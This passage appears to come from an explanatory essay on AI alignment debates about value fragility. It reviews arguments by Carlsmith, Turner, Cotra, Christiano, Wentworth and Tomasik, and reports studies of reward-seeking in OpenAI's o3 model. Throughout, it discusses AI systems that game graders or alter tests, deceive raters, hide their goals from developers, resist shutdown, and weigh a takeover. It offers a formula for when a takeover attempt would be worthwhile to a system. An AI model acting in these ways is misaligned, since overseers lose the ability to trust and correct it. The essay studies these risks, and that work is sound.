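Carlsmith's 2025 essay updates the optimistic case with evidence from language models. These models first learn to predict large amounts of human text, so they have to acquire concepts such as helpfulness and honesty before developers train them to behave well. Carlsmith thinks this makes it more likely that human concepts will shape their motivations, though he recognizes that a system can understand a concept without caring about it. People, in contrast, had no concept of genetic fitness until recently, so evolution could not have used that concept to shape their motivations.

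Carlsmith is also impressed by how easily fairly basic training has produced good behavior, and how well that behavior carries over to situations somewhat unlike those in training. Some people treated the erratic behavior of Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, as evidence that alignment is hard. Carlsmith argues that they should count the absence of more such incidents as evidence that it is easier. When he wrote, in November 2025, models that deceived people or resisted shutdown mostly seemed to pursue recognizable goals, such as finishing a task or avoiding harm. He had not yet seen especially worrying cases of models going rogue in pursuit of strange long-term goals.

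A recognizable goal can still lead to bad behavior, as when a coding agent alters the tests to finish its task. So this part of Carlsmith's evidence counts more against alien goals than for good outcomes from near ones. Good behavior on new inputs supports the view more directly, but most of those inputs gave the model no real chance to seize power.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar reply. They argue that a superintelligent system would *constantly* face situations radically unlike its training, because it would be more intelligent and have more options. Carlsmith agrees that this could happen but doesn't think it must. Developers might increase a system's abilities only while it has no opportunity to go rogue, then train and test it at its new level before giving it more freedom. They might also keep training it on the tasks it performs in use, with other AI systems helping to judge the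 results. His hope rests mainly on systems of intermediate ability, which could do a great deal of safety research if they followed instructions about as reliably as the chatbots of 2025. Carlsmith, who was about to join the AI company Anthropic, still called relying on powerful systems with alien motivations "extremely scary".

Yudkowsky now puts less weight on the missing-item examples. He has written that with current technology "we're not likely to get that kind of close miss", meaning a system that shares most human values but lacks, say, music and freedom. He expects a system to get some parts of the goal roughly right in training, but to give its highest scores outside training to options very different from what its designers hoped for. If so, Grace could be right that d is small wherever anyone has measured it, and Wentworth's e could still be close to 1.

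## The view that the kind of error matters more than its size

Yudkowsky, Grace and Wentworth disagree about how large the error in a learned goal will be. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that some errors are dangerous because of their kind rather than their size. A system with slightly unusual taste in diamonds still pursues diamonds, whereas one that pursues high ratings for its diamond plans has a different goal.

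He criticizes the *evaluator-mediated proxy*, a goal that refers to someone's or something's judgment of a result instead of the result itself. Examples include human approval and passing tests, where the test suite is the evaluator. The evaluator can also be imaginary, as when a system does whatever a wise committee would endorse after a thousand years of thought.

Designers have a practical reason to worry about goals that concern judgments. When they train a system on judgments, such a goal fits the training record at least as well as the intended goal does, and a system that pursues it can benefit from the judge's mistakes.

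### The actor and the grader

Turner considers AI systems in which one part, the actor, proposes plans and another, the grader, scores them. Suppose the designers want diamonds, so the grader predicts how many diamonds each plan would produce. An actor that aims only for the highest score has no reason to prefer a plan that scores well because it would produce many diamonds over one that scores well because the grader overestimates it. The more plans the actor searches, the more likely it is to choose one that the grader has badly overrated, an effect known as the optimizer's curse.

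The argument is about the finished system's goals, so it isn't an objection to using a grader to give rewards during training. It also doesn't depend on anyone tampering with the grader. An actor that aims for plans Albert Einstein would rate highly could search for ones that would have fooled him, even though he is dead. Comparing plans doesn't make someone a "grader-optimizer", Turner's term for an agent that aims to find the plans a grader would rate highest. A man who thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun wants a fun day. He would be a grader-optimizer only if his whole aim in life were to find the plan he would rate as most fun.

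Turner illustrates the difference with a mother whose son has been misbehaving at school. She can make him care about working hard and behaving well, or about doing what she would *judge* to be hard work and good behavior. The two versions of the boy act alike at first. Then the boy who wants good judgments learns that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and, without noticing it, thinks better of plans that bring her son near the teacher. So he works a little less and spends more time around the gym. A far more intelligent version of him might find that some meaningless scribbles on a blackboard make his model of her return a score of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. The boy who wants to work hard rejects any plan that involves not working hard, and has no use for the scribbles.

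Turner's diamond example applies the same comparison to agents that are already very capable. One person is fanatical about pink diamonds and another about white ones. Turner expects superintelligent versions of both to make diamonds, but he doesn't expect this of an AI system that wants high evaluations of how many diamonds its plans produce. He thinks one should explain the difference by tracing what each agent does, because saying only that the two people's goals are closer together hides the mechanism. A plan that fools the evaluator but yields no diamonds fails by either person's standard and succeeds completely by the AI system's.

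But the example depends on Turner counting diamonds of any color. For a designer who intended white diamonds and sees no value in pink ones, a universe of pink diamonds is a total loss, so the pink-lover's error is as bad as the AI system's. An error about content therefore does little harm only if what the learned goal produces has value under the intended goal.

### A report that pleases and a report that helps

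An example with invented numbers helps compare the two kinds of error. An assistant can give its user one of three reports. The table scores each report by approval, by benefit, and by a slightly mistaken idea of benefit that is always off by one point.

| Report | Approval | Benefit | Benefit, slightly misconceived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and good | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Poor | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Persuasive and false | 9 | −5 | −4 |

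If the assistant can't write the persuasive false report, it chooses the honest one under all three goals. Once it can, an assistant that pursues approval chooses the false report, which scores 9 on approval while the honest one scores 8. The user then gets −5 instead of 8, a loss of 13. An assistant that pursues the misconceived idea of benefit still chooses the honest report, so the user loses nothing.

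On the honest and poor reports, approval matches benefit exactly and the misconceived goal is wrong both times, so anyone who compared the goals on those reports alone would call approval closer. By Wentworth's bound, the misconceived goal, with an e of 1, can lose at most 2 points, while approval's e of 14 is too large to guarantee anything. The bound therefore already covers this case, and a skeptic could say that Turner has only described a goal with a large e. But he also predicts that the large errors will be among the options that fool the judge, which a capable approval-seeker has reason to look for.

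The false report does harm only because it gets the highest rating. If the user had rated it 7.9, the judgment would still have been wrong by 12.9 points, but the assistant would have written the honest report. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who debated the argument with Turner online, argues more generally that a grader can have errors and still be good enough, as long as the actor can't exploit them. But Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader were reasonably smarter.

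Those figures are guesses. Turner's view differs from value fragility because it doesn't depend on how many parts human values have, as Yudkowsky's examples do. Turner thinks a superintelligent actor would exploit a grader for petting dogs or planting flowers just as it would exploit one for human values, so simplifying the goal wouldn't help much. The one exception he accepts is a grader that gives 1 to a single fully specified plan and 0 to every other plan. That grader leaves nothing to exploit, but the designers have to know the plan already.

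### Errors a system looks for and errors it runs into

Shah mainly objects that Turner compares an imperfect judge with perfectly instilled values. Training could as easily produce an "almost-value-child", who values challenging work and so enrolls in harder and harder courses while his grades get worse. Designers might mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones, reward the plan that produced them, and end up with a system whose goal is to produce pictures. Or they might reward thoughts about pretty, transparent rocks and later find that the system is filling the universe with quartz.

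Turner replies that values don't have to be exact, because they direct the search for plans and that search isn't aimed at exploiting their errors. He agrees with a reader that the boy who wants to work hard could still make a bad mistake, such as learning some popular neuroscience and asking a friend to operate on his brain to make him less distractible. But Turner claims that this boy doesn't want to fool himself about what counts as hard work, so he will take more care to avoid such mistakes as he gets smarter, whereas the boy who wants good judgments gains from every mistake his mother makes.

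A system's care about its values protects it only from errors as judged by those values. A system that wants transparent rocks has no more reason to avoid quartz than an approval-seeker has to avoid flattery. If training instilled the wrong value, the system's care will preserve the mistake. Shah seems right on this point, which means designers can't choose between the two kinds of goal without knowing how accurately they could instill each.

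Even if Shah's objection is right, some kinds of error are easier to notice than others. A designer who sees a heap of quartz knows that something has gone wrong, at least while the system is too weak to hide or defend the heap. An approval-seeker, however, fails in ways that its judge approves of. If the judge is also the person who would correct the system, this is the kind of slightly wrong goal that people are least likely to fix later.

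How close approval and benefit are as concepts depends partly on how they are described. Turner denies that evaluations are even a close proxy, because "the user is better off" and "the user thinks he is better off" are statements about different things. Most people comparing the two written goals would probably still call them similar, since in everyday life a sincere "yes, that helped" is decent evidence of help.

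In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023), a written dialogue with Eli Tyre, Wentworth gives the example of a day at a theme park where waiting in line takes up 95% of the time but only about 30% of the memory. Someone who rates the day afterward is judging something quite different from the day he had. Errors like this occur in everyday life without an optimizer, though an optimizer would make them worse.

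Wentworth thinks that if designers could give an AI system a human concept of happiness as its goal, the result might be all right, even though the concept is fuzzy. He expects that training on ratings would instead align the system with the rating process. Tyre points out that such training reinforces a mixture of looking good and being good, so some concern for being good should survive.

### What training on human ratings rewards

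Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies AI risk, explains why the mixture might favor looking good. The *Appendices* to her 2022 essay on AI takeover discuss Alex, an imaginary model that a company trains on a wide range of tasks with human feedback and automated rewards. On most tasks, an honest answer gets the best rating. On some, the raters believe something false or can't check the work, and they give a higher rating to an answer that suits them. Suppose this happens on 5 tasks in every 100. A model that is always honest gets the top rating on 95 tasks, while a model that works out what the raters will reward gets it on all 100. Training therefore favors the second model, which looks just as honest as the first on the 95 tasks where honesty is rewarded.

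The obvious remedy is a better judge. Cotra considers a scheme in which Alex talks with third graders while sixth graders judge its honesty, then with sixth graders while ninth graders judge, and so on. The hope is that Alex would learn to be honest with everyone, since someone better informed might always be watching. But a capable model could work out that the judges can be no better informed than the best-informed people the company can hire, and give the answers those people would rate highest. If the medieval Church had trained Alex with its most brilliant scholars as the final judges, the best-rated answers would still have included the scholars' errors.

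Telling Alex to answer as a very wise person would doesn't solve the problem either, because the raters reward what they think a wise person would say. Cotra is more hopeful about asking for proofs and demonstrations in mathematics and physics, where raters can check the work easily and conclusively. In economics or policy, the argument people find most persuasive often isn't the correct one. So the gap between what raters approve of and what is beneficial varies by field, partly because some work is easier to check.

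In the table, a better-informed judge might rate the false report 5 instead of 9, so the assistant would choose the honest report and the loss would fall from 13 to zero. The assistant still wants approval, and the loss returns if it finds a report that fools this judge too. Idealizing the judge reduces outcome distance for a given set of options, sometimes to zero, but whether the reduction lasts depends on whether the judge improves as fast as the search. Shah imagines a judge that can examine all the reasoning behind a plan and won't let the system become much more intelligent unless the judge does too. Turner answers that evaluating a plan isn't easier than generating one if whoever generated it knows how the evaluation works.

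### Approval of actions instead of outcomes

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, had earlier argued that approval is safer to aim at than a goal, which is nearly the opposite of Turner's view. In his proposal, an agent called Arthur estimates how highly a person called Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arthur doesn't pursue outcomes of its own, but it can still be useful because Hugh rates actions by what he expects them to lead to.

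This differs from trying to *get* high ratings. Suppose Hugh would rate action X at 0.6 and action Y at 0.7, but taking X would raise all of his ratings by 0.2, perhaps because X involves flattering him. An agent trying to get the highest rating takes X, since it will receive 0.8 instead of 0.7. Arthur compares both actions using the ratings of the same Hugh, and so takes Y, which Hugh rates higher whether he has been flattered (0.9 to 0.8) or not (0.7 to 0.6). Christiano states the rule using only the differences of 0.2 and 0.1, and the starting ratings are added here for illustration.

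Christiano also expects approval-directed agents to fail gently. If Hugh, the human overseer, is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur, the agent, becomes lackluster, and people notice and fix it, whereas a system with a wrong goal has reason to hide the mistake. Arthur can look for flaws in its own design if Hugh would approve of that, and it can ask Hugh what he wants when it is unsure. The drawback is that Arthur does only what looks good to both of them, so in chess it would play the moves Hugh thinks are good, even when better ones exist. To reduce this problem, Christiano would make Hugh and Arthur more capable together, in small steps.

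Turner replies that the risk of Arthur fooling Hugh depends on how many actions Arthur can choose from. He thinks the problem should be mild if there are only a handful. But if an action can be three paragraphs of English, he expects some possible actions to exploit Hugh's weaknesses badly, and a smart Arthur to find them. The persuasive false report is one such action, and Hugh wouldn't have to change to overrate it. Careless ratings may well produce a lackluster agent, as Christiano says, but ratings that are wrong in a predictable direction produce an agent that errs in the same direction.

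Christiano saw this problem too. He suggested that Arthur's internal steps should also follow Hugh's approval. Under this proposal, Arthur wouldn't start looking for actions that trick Hugh, because Hugh wouldn't approve of looking. This moves the difficulty to the many small judgments Arthur makes while thinking, which a learned stand-in for Hugh would have to supply.

Byrnes tries to rescue part of the idea in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026) by comparing it with pride. A man who admires someone honest would love that person's approval but usually won't lie to get it, because the person he imagines while planning the lie disapproves of it now, even if it might succeed later. Byrnes takes this as evidence that a capable mind can work this way. He leaves two problems open. The imagined judge may differ from the truth, and a judge can't assess an idea they don't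 understand. A commenter added that if imagined approval diverges from what is good, nothing corrects it.

"Caring about approval" covers at least two goals that lead to different outcomes. A system that aims to win future approval has a reason to manipulate the judge. One that follows the judge's present view of each plan mostly doesn't, though it is still vulnerable to the judge's existing mistakes.

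### Whether trained systems pursue evaluations

Turner's argument applies if a system aims at evaluations. It doesn't show that training on evaluations produces such a system, and he stresses that reward shapes an agent's thinking without necessarily becoming its aim. Shah also expects most near-term AI systems to have direct goals, even if people's ratings help to train them. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes gives a human example of learned values that oppose reward. Many people refuse an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicts, although the brain's reward system would score the drug very highly.

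Some designers might deliberately make evaluations an AI's goal. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, proposed agents that optimize user feedback at the top level and measurable signals below it. For a user who wants to get fitter, the signals could be heart rate, sleep and step count. Byrnes objects that an agent could earn more reward by attaching the step tracker to a paint shaker, or by forcing the user to exercise.

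If nobody builds the aim in, whether it arises depends on what training selects. Cotra puts the burden of proof on optimists. She thinks that anyone who expects a powerful model not to seek its raters' approval is claiming to know a specific way in which training falls short of the highest reward. She would change her mind if researchers repeatedly and correctly predicted such shortfalls, for example that a model rewarded for approaching red objects would approach purple ones.

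That seems too demanding, because training can fall short for ordinary reasons. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* notes that many current models probably finish training without some forms of cheating that would have been rewarded, because they never tried them. Training can't strengthen behavior that never occurs. The essay also predicts that a model's earlier training on human text will keep influencing its motivations, though less as reinforcement learning increases.

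*Physics of RL* (2026) offers a small mathematical model of when *reward-seeking*, choosing actions by what the reward process will favor, would win out. Let p be the share of attempts at a task in which the AI system reasons about reward, r the average reward on those attempts, and s the average reward on the others. Then

expected reward = p·r + (1 − p)·s.

If p is 0.01, r is 0.8 and s is 0.5, the total is 0.503, and a higher p would raise it. But s can also grow as the system gets better at the task itself, and if s reaches r before p has risen much, thinking about reward no longer gives an advantage. When the habit of reasoning about reward carries over between kinds of task and task-specific skills don't, each new kind of task strengthens the habit further. The rarer the habit is at the start, the more kinds of task it needs to take hold. The model assumes much of this instead of deriving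 it, and the post warns against taking the details seriously, but the model suggests that today's broad training could favor reward-seeking where narrow training did not.

Some direct evidence comes from *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog. In it, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya examined part of the training of the company's o3 model, before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model reasoned that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Broader reasoning about graders and oversight also increased, in at least one test while the total amount of reasoning stayed about the same. But a model can think about a grader without obeying it. In a test where the model could falsify its answers to a safety board, it reasoned more and more about what would earn reward, but its rate of misconduct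 ended close to where it began.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tried to measure how much a model obeys its grader. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewards compact loops in code and the developer prefers ordinary loops, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If the first copy wrote compact loops 70% of the time and the second 30%, the "grader gap" would be 40 points in the grader's favor. The contrast with the developer matters because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that everyone shared it.

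The grader gap tended to grow across checkpoints of an o3 training run, while the gaps between other authorities stayed near zero. In a test where finishing a task required breaking a promise, the late checkpoint's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded than the early checkpoint's did. The measure also rose as expected, from 33 points to 86, in an open model that other researchers had trained to cheat.

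*Comment on Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* argues that the method reveals which authority a model has learned to put first, such as the grader, the developer or the user. It also notes that it is odd for a company's leaders to have a firm policy on loops. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* includes the more skeptical view that the behavior of Anthropic's Claude Opus looks more like an overpowering urge than an attempt to satisfy a user or fool a judge.

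The criticism matters because the danger Turner describes requires more than deference to a grader. The boy with the scribbles searches for things his mother would wrongly rate highly, whereas a model that writes the kind of loop its grader likes isn't exploiting a mistake. Højmark and colleagues show that a model's beliefs about a grader can change what it does, including whether it keeps a promise, but they didn't test whether it would search for mistakes in the grader's judgment. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* similarly distinguishes a patchwork of habits that leads to cheating on tasks from a competent reward-seeker, which would have reason to find new strategies as they became available.

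Systems that seek reward are not necessarily equally dangerous. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes several similar kinds of system, all of which might behave well in training. One wants high reward on the current *episode*, the stretch of activity that shares a reward. Another wants to keep its influence over how the model behaves once people are using it, and would give up reward to do so. Suppose developers honestly offer a system control of its own training inside a sealed environment. The first kind, if it believes them, sets its reward to the maximum and so reveals its goal, while the second declines and remains undetected. Training harder against the failure that developers can see may therefore favor the second kind.

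Even the same goal, high reward on the current episode, can lead to very different outcomes depending on how long the system believes the episode lasts. A system that expects its reward as soon as it has built one training environment has little time to take power, so it mostly seeks reward by doing the task or cheating on it. If it treats its whole period of use as one episode, seizing control becomes a much more plausible way to secure the reward.

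## The view that closeness depends on the measure and on the situation

If the same goal can be fairly harmless or very dangerous depending on how long an episode lasts, the harm an error does can't depend on the goal alone. Wentworth and Turner each made a version of this point about Grace's earlier post questioning value fragility, but they disagreed about what the debate was missing.

### Wentworth and Turner on what "fragile" means

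Wentworth objected that people talked about distance as if everyone knew how to measure it. Two goals that are close together in human concepts may be far apart in a neural network's representations, and vice versa. He was willing to suppose that value isn't very fragile when people measure distance by their own concepts. But nobody knows how to write that measure down, and under many mathematically simple measures, a small change can lose a great deal of value. For example, one simple measure counts the characters that differ between two written instructions. Adding the word "not" changes only a few characters but can reverse what an instruction means. So he wanted to replace the question "is value fragile?" with "under which measures of distance is value fragile?"

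Shah replied that machine learning is good at learning measures that nobody can write down. Hand-written rules for recognizing speech or objects are fragile too, yet networks do both tasks well. Networks make strange mistakes on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool them. Shah attributed these mistakes to limited image datasets, and predicted that a network that could also touch and act on objects would learn roughly human concepts. Wentworth answered that a network can predict images very well without grouping them as people do, and that safety depends on the grouping. He agreed with Shah about concepts such as trees but didn't expect the same for values, because nobody can yet say what kind of thing values are.

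Turner reviewed Grace's post about a year later and thought that even an agreed measure wouldn't settle the matter. He described value fragility as a *sensitivity*, which is how much the value of the outcome changes when the motives of whoever shapes it change and everything else stays fixed. He called everything else the dynamics, which includes who is optimizing, how hard, and what other people can do about it. A flawed copy of human values does more damage in a superintelligent system that takes the best option it can find than in one that settles for a fairly good option. Recommendation algorithms would have done less harm in a society that had already learned to manage them.

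On Turner's account, this is why people might agree on how close any two goals are and still disagree about whether value is fragile. Those who expect a single system to overtake everyone else quickly will say it is, while those who expect many moderately capable AI services, with incentives that stop anything from going too wrong, will say it isn't.

Wentworth thought leaving the dynamics out was an advantage, because researchers could work out once whether value is fragile under a given measure, then reuse the answer wherever that measure applies. If one AI system rises very fast, the relevant measure probably depends on which things that system treats as similar. If competing companies run by AI shape the future, two outcomes with similar profits may count as close, even if they differ greatly for people.

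Turner still didn't see how a measure of distance could account for the dynamics, so Wentworth wrote the problem out. An agent's choice X leads to a state of the world W, whose value is given by the true utility u(W). Value is robust to replacing u with a slightly different utility u′ if, among the states the agent can actually bring about, the one that maximizes u′ also nearly maximizes u. The dynamics determine which states the agent can bring about.

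Turner said this was basically what he had in mind. Both therefore accept that fragility depends on the kind of change to the goal and on which states can be reached. Turner hadn't decided whether there were good theorems to find.

The set of reachable states captures some of Turner's dynamics better than others. If people can switch a system off, it cannot reach any state that requires running undisturbed for a century. A system that settles for a fairly good option is harder to represent, because it may be able to reach the same states as a maximizer but choose a different one. A full description must include how the system chooses as well as what it can reach.

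### One error, two measures

Wentworth also sketched a small model of how the same distance can be harmless in one direction and serious in another. Near the best possible state, value falls away roughly as it does near the top of a smooth hill. If a state lies a distance d from the best one, in a direction with curvature k, the loss is about

½ × k × d².

Suppose the curvature is 100 in one direction, such as the amount of oxygen in the air, and 0.01 in another, such as the usual color of front doors. A shift of 0.1 from the best oxygen level lowers the value by ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5. The same shift in door color lowers it by ½ × 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.00005, a ten-thousandth as much. If something holds the oxygen at its best level, the system can change only the doors, and every nearby state it can reach is almost as good as the best.

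This measures the error by how far the world moves. One can also measure it by how much the goal changes, and the same formula then gives the opposite result. Wentworth didn't work through this case, but suppose the learned goal is the true utility plus a bonus of 0.1 for each unit moved in one direction. The system keeps moving until another small step would reduce true utility by as much as it increases the bonus, at a distance of 0.1/k.

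| Error | Steep direction (curvature 100) | Flat direction (curvature 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| The world shifts by 0.1 | Loses 0.5 | Loses 0.00005 |
| The goal gains a bonus of 0.1 per unit | World shifts by 0.001, loses 0.00005 | World shifts by 10, loses 0.5 |

The bonus does almost no harm in the steep direction, because the rest of the system's goal quickly outweighs it, but in the flat direction the rest of the goal does little to counter the bonus until the system has gone a long way. So which errors a designer should consider dangerous depends on whether "a small error" means a small change in the world or a small change in the goal.

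Wentworth said the model has a very long list of problems. One is that the formula holds only near the best state, and a shift of 10 may be well outside that region. The usual argument for fragility concerns extreme states nothing like the ones people would choose, so we can't use the model to judge whether that argument is right.

### A worthless future

Several arguments about AI risk appeal to fragility, but they depend on different measures of the distance between goals. The claim that a future run by AI would be worthless to people requires that the learned goal, under extreme optimization, lead to outcomes far from those of the intended goal. This claim doesn't depend on whether the learned goal seemed conceptually close to the intended one or produced good behavior in training.

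Yudkowsky and Soares make this explicit in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book, where they deny that alignment is a single scale. A system that acts nicely 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% nice, and may not leave people anything. They also distinguish between having *part* of human values and having *all* of them at a low weight. A system that gave exactly the right concern for people a millionth of its total weight might use a millionth of the universe to give them good lives. A system that shared most human values but lacked one crucial part might use everything to make a world that people would hate. By most measures of what goals have in common, the second system's goals are much closer to people's, but people would probably prefer the first system.

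Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a system would give even a low weight to the right thing. Suppose it slightly values "free people getting what they want". It might grant any wish within an energy budget, including someone's wish for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or count nearly every life form as a person and build a paradise for nematodes. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as examples, not predictions. The examples make it plausible that such a phrase has terrible readings, but they don't show how often a system that had learned from a great deal of human writing would adopt one.

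The claim also depends on who does the optimizing. Carlsmith asks whether things would be any better if many AI systems with slightly wrong values shared the future. They might divide it up and fill their portions with paperclips, staples and thumbtacks, which people would find as worthless as paperclips alone. Many people still feel that a balance of power would help, even if nobody in it had quite their values. Carlsmith hasn't found a strong argument for this. One reader suggested that agents who have to live with each other reward considerate behavior, so some of what people value survives without anyone aiming at exactly the right goal. That seems right while the agents need each other's cooperation, but they might not always need it.

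### Takeover when it is easy

It is natural to assume that fragility also explains why an AI system would seize control in the first place. Carlsmith argues that the classic case for takeover mostly doesn't use it. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), he lists five things that determine whether an attempt is rational for the system:

- how much it values the best option that doesn't involve takeover
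- how much it values the world after a successful takeover
- how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way
- how likely it is to succeed
- how much it dislikes the results of failure.

The classic argument assumes a system so capable that it could take over very easily and in many different ways. Failure is then too unlikely to matter, and the system can find a route that avoids anything it objects to doing, so its choice depends only on whether control would benefit it at all. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes an AI system that has to make at least one paperclip, and takes over the world so that it can check and recheck that it has done so. Carlsmith finds the silliness of the example instructive, because it makes sense only if the system gives up practically nothing by taking over.

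The same reasoning applies to a system with excellent values, since it too could promote them better if it were in control. So for a system this powerful, an exact match between its goal and the intended one might change only what happens after takeover. But Carlsmith allows that a virtuous system might refuse to take control because doing so would be unfair or illegitimate. That refusal would depend on the system's attitude to taking over, which it could have while being quite wrong about what makes a good future.

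### Takeover when it is hard

If takeover is difficult or risky, a slight benefit is no longer enough, and the value the system places on a human-run world matters a great deal. Fragility applies from the AI system's side, since the system might see a future optimized by people as nearly worthless.

Carlsmith's factors can be put into a simple formula. Let a successful takeover be worth 1 to the system, less a cost c for the things it dislikes doing along the way. Let a failed attempt be worth f and a human-run world h. With a chance p of success, an attempt is worthwhile only if

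p(1 − c) + (1 − p)f > h.

With no costs and f = 0, this is the earlier example, where the chance of success has to exceed h. Suppose instead that c is 0.2 and f is −1, so failure is as bad as an effortless success would be good. A system that values a human-run world at only 0.01 would try only if its chance of success were above 56%. One that values it at 0.9 would never try, because even certain success is worth only 0.8. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a system with goals very far from human ones could still have reason to behave, at least until its chances improved.

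Several things can raise h without bringing the goals closer together. A system that cares only about the next year has no stake in what people would do with the galaxies. People could also make credible commitments to share power or resources with AI systems. One reader of Carlsmith's essay expected almost no overlap between human and AI values, doubted that commitments to share the future would work, and put h very close to zero.

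Matthew Barnett, another reader, objected that an AI system could sell its labor and lawfully buy an enormous number of paperclips. He argued that war is wasteful and can fail, and that other AI systems would have their own reasons to resist. He added that almost no one else on Earth fully shares his values, yet the rest of the world hasn't violently disempowered him. Even an easy takeover might not be worth it if lawful trade gave the system nearly as much. His argument is strongest while people still have something the system wants and can't easily take. He said that it doesn't cover cases in which people peacefully hand over control.

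In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) points out that a system which valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would count as misaligned, but nobody would expect it to disempower humanity as a result. He thinks the argument that misaligned systems would do so needs a much stronger form of misalignment. One candidate is "catastrophic underweighting", where a system gives far too little negative weight to some kinds of human disempowerment. Another is "rapid swamping", where a system values some other goal so much that achievable amounts of it outweigh the harm of disempowering people. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

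This demand is fair when takeover is hard. Carlsmith can answer it with his version of the argument when takeover is easy, because a system with many routes to power may find one that does little harm by its own standards. Thorstad would still want evidence that those standards are bad enough for that route to be a catastrophe for people.

Thorstad also raises a problem about what counts as a nearby goal. In 2021, Turner and colleagues proved that having more options tends to be useful under most goals. To define "most," they shuffle a set of rewards among the possible states and count how many of the shuffled versions favor each action. Shutdown leads to a single state that the agent can never leave, so most shuffled versions favor avoiding shutdown.

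An agent that values being shut down at 3 and every other state at 2 or less will shut down. If the values of shutdown and a state in another room worth 1 are swapped, the agent will go to that room instead. The swap is a small change to the list of values, but slightly different training would not necessarily have produced an agent with the swapped values.

Thorstad then imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states. Once inside, the agent does things like counting sheep and can never leave. By the same counting method, most shuffles now favor entering Dreamland. A defender could reply that a sophisticated agent would see all these states as much the same, but then the number of states was a poor guide to the agent's behavior in the first place. The theorem is still true, but what it predicts about trained systems depends on how the world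 is divided into states.

### Continued human correction

A plan in which people keep correcting AI systems needs a small behavioral distance on a narrow set of acts, those open to a system when it has a real chance to go rogue. As Byrnes and Carlsmith argued, such a plan doesn't need an accurate goal for the long-run future.

An average over all behavior can easily miss rare but serious departures from what a system's designers wanted. For example, suppose that 100 of a million tasks give a system a real chance to disable its oversight. One system departs from what its designers wanted on 100,000 tasks, but never on those 100. A second departs on only 10 tasks, and in all 10 it disables the oversight. The first differs from the intended behavior 10% of the time and the second 0.001% of the time, but the second is the one people might be unable to correct.

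Two goals that sound almost identical can also lead to different behavior in some situations. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith wants a system to check whether each action follows the instructions. A nearby goal is to follow instructions as much as possible over time. The two lead to the same behavior on most tasks. But if someone tells the system to shut down, the first goal favors obeying, while the second gives it a reason to refuse, because it can follow more instructions later if it stays on. A designer could therefore learn much more about which goal the system has from how it handles shutdown than from how it handles ordinary requests.

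Yudkowsky and Soares agree, writing in their supplement that getting human preferences exactly right matters much less in practice than a system's willingness to let people fix their mistakes. But they think this willingness conflicts with the system's ability to steer toward its goals, and so will be hard to preserve as the system becomes more capable. Carlsmith accepts that alien motivations make behavior on new inputs harder to predict. He hopes to limit the danger partly by restricting what a system can do, which reduces the number of inputs on which it has to behave well. This can work only while people still control the system's options.

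### When a near miss is worse than a wide one

Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, argues on his website Reducing Suffering that a closer goal can do harm, not just fail to help. An AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips has no goals involving minds that can suffer, except perhaps as a means to making paperclips. A system that has learned almost the right values would have goals involving such minds, and might create vast numbers of them in the wrong condition.

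Tomasik gives two examples. In SignFlip, a system contains a perfect copy of human values, but an error reverses the sign and the system minimizes them. The result is by definition the worst future the system can bring about. He calls this a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic. In MisconfiguredMinds, people ask a system to fill the universe with happy creatures, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly off, and the creatures suffer from severe mental illness. Their suffering would be far less concentrated than in SignFlip, since the system isn't aiming at it.

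He also gives a real example of a sign error. In 2016, an aide to John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, asked the campaign's computer staff about a suspicious email. A staff member meant to call it "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", and hackers got into Podesta's account. A gibberish reply would have been safer than this almost correct one.

As a rough illustration of the argument, suppose that by default the future will contain a millionth of the suffering it could contain. A system that wants to reduce suffering can then remove at most that millionth, while a system with the opposite goal would create nearly all the suffering possible. If the chance of such a reversal is one in 100,000, the expected increase in suffering is about ten times the largest possible reduction. On these assumptions, giving an AI system a concern for suffering increases expected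 suffering whenever the chance of a reversal is above one in a million.

Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and has no settled view on whether its conclusion holds in practice. The one-in-a-million figure is a guess. The calculation counts only suffering, so someone who also values happiness would have to include the enormous good that a well-aligned system might do. Designers can also guard against reversed signs, for instance with error-correcting memory or by having independent teams specify the goal.

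If Tomasik is right, the risk from near misses first rises and then falls as alignment research improves. There are no near misses without such research, because systems end up with goals like making paperclips, and none with perfect research. The risk is highest somewhere in between, and nobody knows which side of the peak current work is on. Tomasik therefore favors research aimed specifically at avoiding near misses over doing more or less alignment research in general.

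Tomasik's two examples don't support the argument equally well. SignFlip differs from the intended goal by only one symbol, but most people would call "maximize human values" and "minimize human values" opposites. A reversed system would also behave terribly in any ordinary test, unless the error came after testing or the system hid its aim. MisconfiguredMinds is a real case of conceptual closeness, since both goals are about happy minds, and a slightly wrong idea of happiness could go undetected through a good deal of testing. But Tomasik expects much less suffering in this case than in SignFlip.

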